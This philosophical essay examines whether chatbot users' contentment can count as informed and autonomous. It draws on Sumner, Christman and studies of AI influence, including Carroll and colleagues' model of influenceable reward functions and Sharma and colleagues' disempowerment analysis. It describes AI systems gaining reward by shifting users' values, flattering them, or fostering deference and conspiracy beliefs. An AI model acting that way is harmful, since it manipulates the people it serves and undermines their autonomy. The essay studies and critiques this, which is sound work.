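Petersen imagines a case in which you judge the same period of your life differently at different times. In period A you are very happy, but you are wrong about something that matters to you. In period B you learn the truth and judge that A did not go well for you. By period C you are older and have different values. You still know the truth about A, but you now think it was a good time. You are informed and autonomous in both B and C, so both judgements are authentic in Sumner's sense, yet they contradict each other.

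Petersen suggests that Sumner could let a person's latest judgement decide. How well you were doing in A would then change whenever you changed your mind about it. People might accept that oddity in a theory of their own lives, but it is more dangerous when a chatbot can influence the latest judgement.

### Mara before and after

Mara at first cares four times as much about friendship as about comfort, and later her standards shift to the reverse. We can score every outcome with either set of weights, including the outcomes she never reaches.

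| Outcome | By her original weights | By her shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Help: friends and a choir | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Shifted standards: quiet evenings | 3.4 | 7.6 |

Mara is better off with friends by her original weights, but with quiet evenings by her shifted ones. If a researcher asks her in the spring whether she endorses the change, she will probably say yes, because she is judging the change by the values it gave her. She would say the same whether the chatbot had persuaded her with good arguments or worn her down, so we would learn very little from a yes, although we would learn a lot from a no. Asking her before she started would have favoured her original weights in the same way.

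Averaging the two columns favours help over quiet evenings, 6.5 to 5.5, but it assumes that a point means the same by both standards. It also counts every set of values, so if a chatbot talked Mara into a third set, that set's scores would enter the average too.

A change of standards doesn't always cause this problem. Owen's rating would fall if he made friends and came to expect more of people, but his old and new standards both rank the life with friends first. His ratings mislead only if we compare one made by his old standard with one made by his new standard. Mara's problem remains even when we judge both outcomes by the same standard, because her two standards rank them differently.

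### A model in which values can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard tool for describing how a system learns to act. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, known as the horizon.

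The standard version has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can now change the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability of moving to state s′ and cognitive state θ′ after action a

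Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same step differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version the person could become. Mara's situation is ambiguous by this definition, but Owen's isn't.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and would currently score it −100. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, while the believer would want it always to show him the material, even if he stopped believing.

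To train a system for Bob, a developer has to decide whose score counts at each step. Four answers seem natural.

Suppose the developer counts his values at each moment. The first exposure costs 100 points and each later one earns 100, so from the third step onwards it pays to convert him. Mara's case works in the same way. Suppose that being talked out of friendship annoys her, so she rates her life 2 in the first month and 7.6 in every month after that, while help would give her a steady 6.8. After n months, shifting her standards has earned more if

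2 + 7.6(n − 1) > 6.8n

which is true from the eighth month. A system that adds up her ratings over half a year will help her, and one that adds them up over a year will change her mind. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to bring the change about.

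Counting only a person's final values is worse, because their earlier objections are ignored. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant that learns to maximize her eventual satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health, so that she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this rule, since raters judge a reply when it may already have flattered them.

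Counting only the initial values removes that temptation and gives the right answer for Mara. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he drifts away. Asking him again every so often may not help, because he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. Initial values can also lead a person into a life they will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he won't be able to stand it if he becomes one. A system that counts only his initial values will encourage him to take up poetry and then keep him at it for the rest of his life.

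The last option is to look for agreement. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every reachable version of the person thinks it at least as good as a system that does nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total according to R_θ. Among the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues keep those that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. They regard this caution as the rule's main weakness, since in many settings the system won't be allowed to do anything.

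The rule can also be too permissive. Help and quiet evenings are each better than having no chatbot by both of Mara's standards, but neither is better than the other by both, so the rule allows the chatbot to do either. It doesn't rule out either option because her weights cover her friendships and comfort but not how she came to her views. Bob's scores do include a dislike of the influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent wishes about being influenced only indirectly, through scores like Bob's.

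It also matters how Mara's life would have gone without the chatbot. If she would have raised her friendships from 2 to 4, her original weights would have given that life 4.2, so the quiet evenings, at 3.4, would fail the test.

Carroll and colleagues examine four more rules. A developer could use the values the person would have had if the system had never existed, but this gives up the chance to improve those values. The developer could forbid the system from causing any departure from those values, which usually means it does nothing. The developer could build a system that looks only one step ahead, which can't plan a long campaign of influence but may still learn to serve clickbait. Or the developer could choose one privileged set of values and use it throughout. Sumner's theory in effect recommends this, with the informed and autonomous person as the privileged judge, but Petersen's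 periods B and C show that one life may contain two such judges.

These examples are tiny and involve no real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows everybody's values and how they will change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when nobody is uncertain about the facts. That seems right, but it shows only that no simple rule works everywhere. A developer with one product and some knowledge of its users may need a much less general rule.

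### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Some later work avoids the question by accepting a person's current preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants keep up with users whose preferences change over many conversations. It generates the users artificially, so the life event that caused each change is known, and it counts the latest preference as the correct one. This assumes that the past matters only through its effect on the user's current state. That is sensible if someone now wants shorter answers, but it can't help with Mara, whose past conversations are the whole reason for doubting her current preference.

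*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift between rounds of feedback, developers should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from careful thought, and may want to ignore others. To tell them apart, developers have to understand why the judgements changed. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a similar problem can arise for a whole society. A single system could satisfy people more easily if they all wanted the same things, so it might gain from making their preferences alike.

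Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people and try to set limits. In their scheme a system should still try to improve people's lives, subject to five constraints:

1. The person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not pull too hard against each other.
2. The person should endorse the course of events when they look back from the end.
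3. Their preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
4. The factual errors behind their preferences should not grow.
5. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Shifted standards easily pass the first constraint, because Mara's wish for a quiet evening no longer conflicts with anything she values. It does conflict in the comfort case, where she still misses having friends. Shifted standards pass the second constraint for the same reason that her yes told us little. They pass the fourth because Kanwal and Tran apply it only to factual mistakes, and Mara has made none. The fifth gives some support for helping her, since having friends would leave her with more choices later.

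We must therefore rely mostly on the third constraint, which limits how far preferences may move. Mara's preferences have moved 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, adding up the change in each weight, and a strict limit would catch that. It would also catch someone who moved the same distance in the opposite direction, from comfort to friendship, because a limit on distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline should depend on the setting; for example, a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They also admit that protecting people's existing course is wrong when that course includes addiction or violence, and that someone must then decide which changes are improvements.

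### Therapy, education and parenthood

The obvious fix is to judge everything by a person's original values, but this gives the wrong answer in settings people enter in order to be changed. It does protect Mara and Bob, and it is easy to explain to users.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have begun to question them. A good therapist would not treat his first answers as final. Similarly, a student who thinks statistics is pointless may rate every lesson badly by the values she started with, but a successful course will change those values. Kanwal and Tran mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about how to learn can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories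 changes the preferences.

One could reply that Charlie and the student share deeper aims with their later selves. He wants to feel better, and she wants to understand things. If we hold only those aims fixed, both can change in other ways. This works when the change is about means, or when the person has asked for the change. It helps less when the deeper aims change too.

Parenthood often changes people in that deeper way. Suppose Nadia gives freedom a weight of 0.8 and family a weight of 0.2. Without children, her life would score 8 for freedom and 3 for family, so she would rate it 7.0. With a child, the scores would be 3 and 9, and she would rate it only 4.2. She has a child anyway, perhaps because her partner wants one, and her weights reverse. She now rates her life 7.8 and would rate a childless life 4.0.

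Nadia's numbers have the same form as Mara's. Each version of her prefers the life that goes with its values. Yet few people would conclude that parenthood had manipulated her, or that she should go on judging her life by the values of somebody without children. Carroll and colleagues make the same general point when they note that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Here are the four main rules, applied to both women:

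| Whose values count | Mara | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Her original values | Friends | No child |
| Her final values | Quiet evenings | Child |
| Her values at each moment | Quiet evenings, given enough time | Child, given enough time |
| All of them, by agreement | Friends or quiet evenings | No child |

The first rule works for Mara, but it would require Nadia to avoid every change her younger self couldn't appreciate. The second allows Nadia to change, but it also allows a chatbot to change Mara. Agreement handles both cases badly, since it permits what the chatbot did to Mara and rules out Nadia having a child. If the two cases differ, it must be in something the numbers don't measure, probably how each woman came to change.

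### Growth and imposition

Christman's original test depends on whether the person would have resisted had she watched the new value form. The deciding judgement is therefore that of the earlier Mara, or at least of Mara while she was changing. This protects her fairly well if she considers the whole six months at once, but if she examines one evening at a time, she may find each step too small to resist. The test is also hard on Nadia, who might well have resisted if she had watched her love of freedom fade.

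In his later work, Christman lets the person who now has the value decide, whatever she thinks of how she acquired it. His *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow this devotion on learning where it came from, her autonomy is in doubt.

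Christman asks whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she came to have it. She would then experience the trait as an outside constraint, want to be rid of it and resist its effects. She can be autonomous without embracing the trait wholeheartedly, since most people live with some inner conflict. But she must be able to change the traits she rejects. A drug addict who understands his addiction perfectly but can't stop is not autonomous with respect to it.

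The later test suits Nadia much better. She can know how having a baby changed her priorities and not want to go back. But when Mara takes the test, it has the same weakness as retrospective endorsement, because she judges the history of her new values by those same values. She may read six months of messages, notice how often they belittled friendship, and feel grateful for the advice.

Christman tries to prevent this by requiring that nothing has distorted the reflection. He rules out drugs that prevent concentration, torture and intimidation, and an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach fairly independent conclusions. The last of these covers the first version of Hawkins' trusting daughter, whose school punished girls for thinking for themselves. It doesn't cover the second version, who picked up the same values in an ordinary way from parents she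 loved. Mara's position is probably closer to the second, because she has other sources of advice and nobody punishes her for disagreeing. If reflecting with values that someone else encouraged counted as distortion, no one would meet Christman's requirement.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds Christman's test unclear about people who neither fully approve of a trait nor feel deeply alienated from it. Mara would be one of them if she read the messages, felt slightly foolish and kept her quiet evenings anyway. If Christman excludes only deep alienation, he counts many people who are uneasy about a trait as autonomous. If he also excludes milder forms, his test becomes as demanding as the wholehearted approval he wanted to avoid requiring. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous and ask what could defeat that presumption, which is close to Sumner's view that the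 burden of proof lies with the doubter.

Christman asks what a person would feel if she reflected, so she can pass his test without ever reflecting. The reviewer of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that someone could spend her life in "the deepest dogmatic slumber" and still count as fully autonomous, and that other people could decide this for her. The second complaint is serious when those people are a company that profits from the answer, because a developer shouldn't be able to clear its own chatbot by predicting that Mara wouldn't mind.

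Christman recognises that actual reflection has its own problems. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue while married to someone else. He reflects on his feelings and persuades himself that they are only a relative's friendly concern, but his jealousy shows that he is wrong. Mara could likewise conclude, after careful thought, that she no longer needs anyone, and be mistaken.

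### What evidence would decide a real case

The first step is to find out whether Mara's old and new standards conflict. This requires a record of what she cared about before she started, and how she would then have ranked a life with friends against a life of quiet evenings. Her memory in the spring is a poor substitute, since her new values may affect it. If her old and new standards rank the lives in the same order, as Owen's do, nobody has to choose between the standards.

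When the judgements conflict, the next question is what caused the change. If people like Mara who used no chatbot, or used one that never discouraged friendship, changed just as much over the same winter, the chatbot probably had little to do with it. If they didn't, the content of the conversations matters. The conversations look more like teaching if the chatbot gave her reasons on both sides that she could weigh, and more like campaigning if it kept returning to the same theme whatever she said.

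What a person agreed to in advance also matters. Charlie may have come to therapy because he was tired of how he thought, in which case he would favour the change even by his original values. Nadia knew that children change people, even if she couldn't know what it would be like. Mara, however, came for company. Prior consent to a change is good evidence that it wasn't imposed, although consent that a chatbot obtained late in the conversations would raise the same doubts.

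Finally, somebody other than the chatbot should show Mara what happened and ask whether she wants to keep her new standards. One conversation isn't enough. Christman's later definition, as Quante quotes it, requires sustained reflection "over a variety of conditions". She might answer differently after a month without the chatbot, or after a good evening with a colleague. If she wants to give up the new standards on most of these occasions, that settles the matter against the chatbot, because she rejects them even though it has shaped her judgement.

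The case is hard when the evidence conflicts. Mara ranked friends first in the autumn, similar people didn't change, she never asked to be talked out of friendship, and she has now read every message and is content. She would have resisted the change beforehand, but she isn't alienated from it now. Other people should probably respect her present view when they deal with her, because it is the only one she can live by and nobody has the standing to overrule it. But the 7.6 shouldn't count as the chatbot's achievement. Crediting a chatbot with the approval of people it changed without their asking would reward it for changing more of them, even if they end up as content as Mara. Her original ranking is the better guide for judging the chatbot, and by that ranking it took her from 2.6 to 3.4 when it could have helped her reach 6.8.

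## Whether informed and autonomous judgement can be measured in chatbot users

Judging a chatbot by the standards Mara held in the autumn requires knowing what they were. The company behind the chatbot has her messages, but people rarely write down what they value before asking for advice. Researchers running trials could ask her, but most have asked participants about mood instead. Sumner's conditions are even harder to observe because both concern hypothetical reactions. Researchers have therefore measured proxies, some closer to the conditions than others.

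### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The largest attempt is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

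Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland. It might push them, without their noticing, towards the view that jobs should come before wildlife. Or the person might understand the facts and care about the forest but, short of time, submit a comment written by the chatbot that misstates their position.

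The first of these resembles a failure of Sumner's information condition but is stricter, because it would count the mistake about the heroic grandfather, which Sumner's condition allows. The second resembles a failure of autonomy. By values, Sharma and colleagues mean principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think people have to discover these for themselves. Sumner would probably agree, but Sharma and colleagues have no equivalent of Christman's test for whether a value is really yours. The third has no counterpart in Sumner's theory, which is about how people judge their lives, not whether they act on their judgement.

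Sharma and colleagues leave satisfaction out of their definition of empowerment. They say that somebody who values deep friendships, sees her situation clearly and keeps trying to make friends can be empowered even if she doesn't succeed. Mara in the comfort case is similar, since she still wants friends and knows she has none.

### What a transcript can show

A transcript seldom reveals someone's values or what they did after closing the app, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about their own health. Whether that power harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses it.

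They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the rating depends mostly on what the chatbot does, such as confirming a delusion. For value judgements and actions, it depends mostly on how much of the deciding the user leaves to the chatbot. Occasionally asking Claude's opinion on a moral question but keeping the final say is rated mild, while regularly letting it settle what is right and wrong is rated moderate.

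Mara's false belief would probably show up on this scale. In one group of conversations with moderate potential, users asked about glances, emoji or the timing of a text, and Claude confidently told them that the other person loved them. But Claude had no way of knowing whether this was true, and a correct guess would get the same rating as a wrong one.

Her shifted standards would be much easier to miss. She never asks the chatbot what she should value, but its replies keep returning to the idea that friendship is overrated. On the published scale, subtle influence on a user who keeps her own authority is mild, and most reported rates include only moderate and severe cases. Each evening's conversation might also look harmless on its own. The scale for value judgements therefore mostly measures deference, and people can defer for good reasons, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

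### How the classifier worked

The conversations came from one week, 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio, which has language models read the conversations and pass on only statistics and general summaries, to protect users' privacy. The analysis had three main steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations that had nothing to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the 1,499,397.
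2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four circumstances that might make harm more likely, namely treating the chatbot as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that the harm had happened.
3. The model described what it had seen, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions together.

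To check Opus 4.5's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. With only four levels, a random guess comes within one level between half and three quarters of the time, so the 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be on a longer scale. An error of one level can also move a conversation from mild to moderate, which adds it to the published rates. Fifty conversations rated by one person give little reason to trust a classifier on a question as disputed as whether someone's values are being distorted.

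In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the Haiku screening step discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential.

### How often it happened

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

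Rates differed widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or society and culture. In software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use, the rate was below 1%. A user who had 150 typical conversations about relationships would expect about 12 to have moderate or severe potential, but a few users probably account for many of the cases.

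Both the potential for harm and signs of actual harm were more common when users were vulnerable, attached to or dependent on Claude, or treated it as an authority. Signs of actual harm were especially common when users were attached to Claude or deferred to it. This fits Hawkins' point that people don't resist influence from those they trust. But people in trouble may also seek out an authority, so the association doesn't show that trust caused the harm.

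In the summaries, users who deferred on questions of value nearly always asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and rarely argued with it. In one group, Claude told people how they should spend money, date or use their free time, and they often adopted its norms as their own. This resembles the shift in Mara's standards, except that these users had asked for the guidance. A single conversation can't show whether the new standards lasted, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries were not always perfectly faithful to the conversations.

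### Messages people regretted

Claude Opus found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). In one group of about 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. They came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

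This kind of regret is the closest thing in the data to Sumner's test. The user learned how the message had turned out, reconsidered, and rejected it by their own standards, so nobody else had to decide what they should have written.

But people can only regret what they have noticed. Another group of about 50 users had come to believe conspiracy theories and other distortions, and had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting people. Most still held these beliefs, so they saw nothing to regret. Someone whose standards changed, as Mara's did, would also see nothing to regret.

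Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual value judgement distortion in their main sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they never found a confirmed case to check the classifier against. A case would also be detected only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, which most people have no reason to reopen. The researchers therefore regard their rates of actual harm as lower bounds.

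### What users approved of

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings of potential to more than 500,000 conversations with this feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

When the harm was actual, approval depended on whether the user was likely to have noticed it. Approval was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was much lower when their actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, and the signs of this often included regret. A thumbs up is therefore a poor guide to whether satisfaction is informed, since people seem to withdraw approval only once they know something has gone wrong.

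Users who give a thumbs up or down may differ from those who don't, and each rating covers the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some may like handing decisions over and would say so if asked. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential also became more common in the feedback data over the year, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

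They also tested a preference model, the kind of program that supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Opus labelled every reply as disempowering or not. The researchers then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large sets. If the model had scored disempowering replies higher, their share of the selected replies would have grown with the size of the set, but it hardly changed.

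This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, was roughly indifferent. That is better than one would expect from the thumbs ratings, though the prompts were artificial and the labels noisy. Opus sometimes labelled two replies with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A user who trusts the chatbot may follow the advice just as readily either way.

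### The limits of studying one's own product

Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which had an interest in the result. The company also used its own models to screen, rate and summarise conversations with Claude. If Claude Opus has the same blind spots as Claude Sonnet about what counts as flattery, it will miss that flattery in the conversations it reads.

The findings are not especially flattering to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots. But outsiders have no access to the conversations, so they can't check whether they agree with the ratings.

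The more serious limit is that the researchers looked at each conversation separately. Mara's standards shift over six months, so no single conversation shows the change. Following the same people over time, with a comparison group, requires a trial.

### Trials that measured how people felt

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people each had three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot. Another 193 wrote journal entries on twelve topics, spending about a minute on each. The topics ranged from gratitude to depression, and after each one people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

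People were happier after using the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics. The benefit was greatest for sad topics, growing by an estimated 1.4 points with each step from the happiest topic to the saddest, or about 16 points across the whole list. The two groups' first messages were similar in length and tone, which suggests that the chatbot's replies made the difference. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90% of cases, and on sad topics users' own messages gradually became more positive too.

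That would be a good result if the chatbot had comforted them, and a worse one if it had persuaded them that their lives were better than the facts supported. We can't distinguish these cases with one question about momentary happiness. The timing may also have favored the chatbot, since its users rated their happiness about five minutes after they began writing about something painful, while the journal writers did so after about one minute.

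*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Among those who had a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, about matters such as their health, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. The article reports that about 60% of people followed the advice even on severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, but their wellbeing did not improve.

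People can follow advice and still think for themselves. Landes and others (cited in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*) varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. To find out whether Luettgau's participants were persuaded or merely deferential, researchers would have to give some of them bad advice or bad reasons and see whether they still complied.

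A longer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by adding a set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations at different strengths. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

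On a scale from 0 to 100, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on the first day and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. People grew sadder when each week's conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with a warm chatbot. About 23% of participants liked their chatbot less over the month but wanted it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm chatbot caused this pattern in one extra person for every 23 who used it.

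None of this made them feel better over the month. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into an emotional health score and a social health score. The warm versions changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than those who discussed politics.

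These results are precise for an average member of the public, and they make it unlikely that warmth in a chatbot does most people much good or harm within a month. They are less informative about induced contentment. The questionnaires mostly cover symptoms and company, while Mara's rating in the shifted standards case rises mainly because she judges her life differently. A trial could find no change in her loneliness score even if her view of her life had changed.

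### Trials that measured what people believed or valued

Kirk and colleagues also measured beliefs about the chatbot itself. After a month with a warm version, people placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They were 11 points more inclined to say AI assistants seem conscious, and 5 points more inclined to say they really are. The 5-point increase did not appear in a second group of 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once.

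These beliefs matter for the information condition. Suppose a lonely user is content because she thinks the chatbot cares about her. If learning that it doesn't would make her less content, her belief is as relevant as Mara's false belief about her friends. Kirk and colleagues explained the research to all participants at the end of the trial, which would have been a natural time to collect the wellbeing ratings again.

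Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people's beliefs about their own conduct. They found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. A preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of two experiments with 1,604 people.

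In the first, 804 people read about a quarrel in which most human judges had found the main character in the wrong. They imagined being that character and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the judges. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards people rated, from 1 to 7, how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

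| Experiment | Effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects in the live conversation are smaller, but they come from a single conversation about a real event. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

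A possible explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and said less about their point of view. In that case people felt more in the right partly because they lacked relevant information, and some might have changed their minds on hearing the other side. But they might also have come to think that they owed other people less. People's ratings of how right they were can rise for either reason, so the ratings don't separate Sumner's two conditions. The two experiments also had no control group without a chatbot, so the difference could be partly due to the other chatbot making people more self-critical.

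Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to tracking people's standards. They recruited 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot had access to earlier sessions, another had access to what people had said about themselves in a long survey, and a third had neither. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, including those towards advice from AI and from people, before the first session and after the last.

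People came to see the chatbot as more competent, more useful or closer to them mainly because they talked to it repeatedly, and less because it was personalised. Personalised chatbots did differ from the others in how much people disclosed to them and how receptive people were to their advice. Seeking advice from AI also affected how willing people said they were to seek it from other humans. This resembles part of the change in Mara, since it concerns what someone looks to other people for. But five days is a short time for such a change, and an attitude to advice is much narrower than a standard for judging a life.

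They also cite a 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and others, in which longer exposure to AI made people less satisfied with their interactions with other humans. This could mean that a patient, agreeable chatbot leads people to expect more of their friends. But if Cheng and colleagues are right that sycophantic chatbots make people less willing to apologise, the friendships may also have got worse. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask the friends whether the friendships had changed.

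| Trial | People | Duration | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heffner and colleagues | 527 | One session | Momentary happiness |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One conversation, with a follow-up | Whether people followed advice, and wellbeing |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | Mood, wellbeing, attachment, beliefs about AI |
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | 800 | One conversation | Belief in being right, willingness to make amends |
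| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days | Closeness, disclosure, attitudes to advice |

### A test of debriefed judgement

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings from single sessions miss harms that build up gradually, and recommend delayed measures such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. Testing Sumner's conditions requires a more specific measure, a debriefed judgement. The researcher tells people the relevant facts, including how the system influenced them, and then asks them to rate their lives again.

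A trial could obtain one in six steps:

1. **Record standards and beliefs.** Participants rate their lives from 0 to 10. They then choose between short descriptions of lives, such as one with close friends and one with pleasant evenings alone. They say how they think a few named friends see them, and, if everyone agrees, the researchers ask the friends.
2. **Randomise.** Some participants use the chatbot being tested, some use a chatbot that discusses only practical matters, and some use none.
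3. **Rate.** After three months, everyone answers the first set of questions again.
4. **Disclose.** Participants learn what their friends said. Those who used a chatbot also get a plain report of the themes its messages kept returning to, with examples, and of what its developer trained it to increase.
5. **Rate again.** They do this two weeks later, when the first shock has worn off.
6. **Repeat after a break.** Participants stop using the chatbot for a month and answer once more.

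The group without a chatbot shows how ratings and standards would have changed anyway, for instance with the arrival of spring. The group with the practical chatbot shows the effect of having something to talk to every evening. Researchers should also leave part of each group undisturbed at step 4, because people may answer differently the second time just from having thought about the question.

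The obvious problem with disclosure is that bad news makes people miserable. Mara's rating might fall because her friends' answers hurt her, and stay low for a while even if she later decided that they didn't matter much. For this reason, the practical chatbot's users need to hear from their friends too. Here are some invented averages:

| Group | At the start | After three months | After disclosure |
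|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot being tested | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Practical chatbot | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The tested chatbot seems to have raised ratings by 1.3 points more than the practical one. After disclosure, its users' ratings fall by 1.2 points, but this drop alone overstates how much of the gain was false, because the other group's ratings also fall by 0.4 points on hearing the same sort of news. The gap between the groups shrinks from 1.3 to 0.5, so 0.8 points of the gain depended on people not knowing what was disclosed, and 0.5 remained.

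This calculation combines facts about people's lives with facts about how the chatbot influenced them. To separate Sumner's two conditions, information and autonomy, half the participants could hear from their friends first and then read the report on the chatbot, while the other half did so in the opposite order. All of them would rate their lives after hearing from their friends and again after reading the report.

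People also tend to say what they think researchers want to hear. Somebody who has just read a report on how a chatbot influenced her may feel it is polite to disown her new opinions. To reduce this effect, researchers could give the practical chatbot's users a truthful report in the same format, so that receiving a report didn't in itself suggest that something was wrong. They could also tell a random half of participants that some experts expect chatbots to improve people's judgement, and tell the other half that some expect the opposite. If the two groups' answers differ a lot, the answers mostly reflect what people thought was expected.

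Behaviour is harder than a rating to adjust out of politeness. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. A trial about friendship could offer everyone a free place in a local club. If someone says she still values friends but turns down every invitation, the researchers learn something they would miss from her rating alone.

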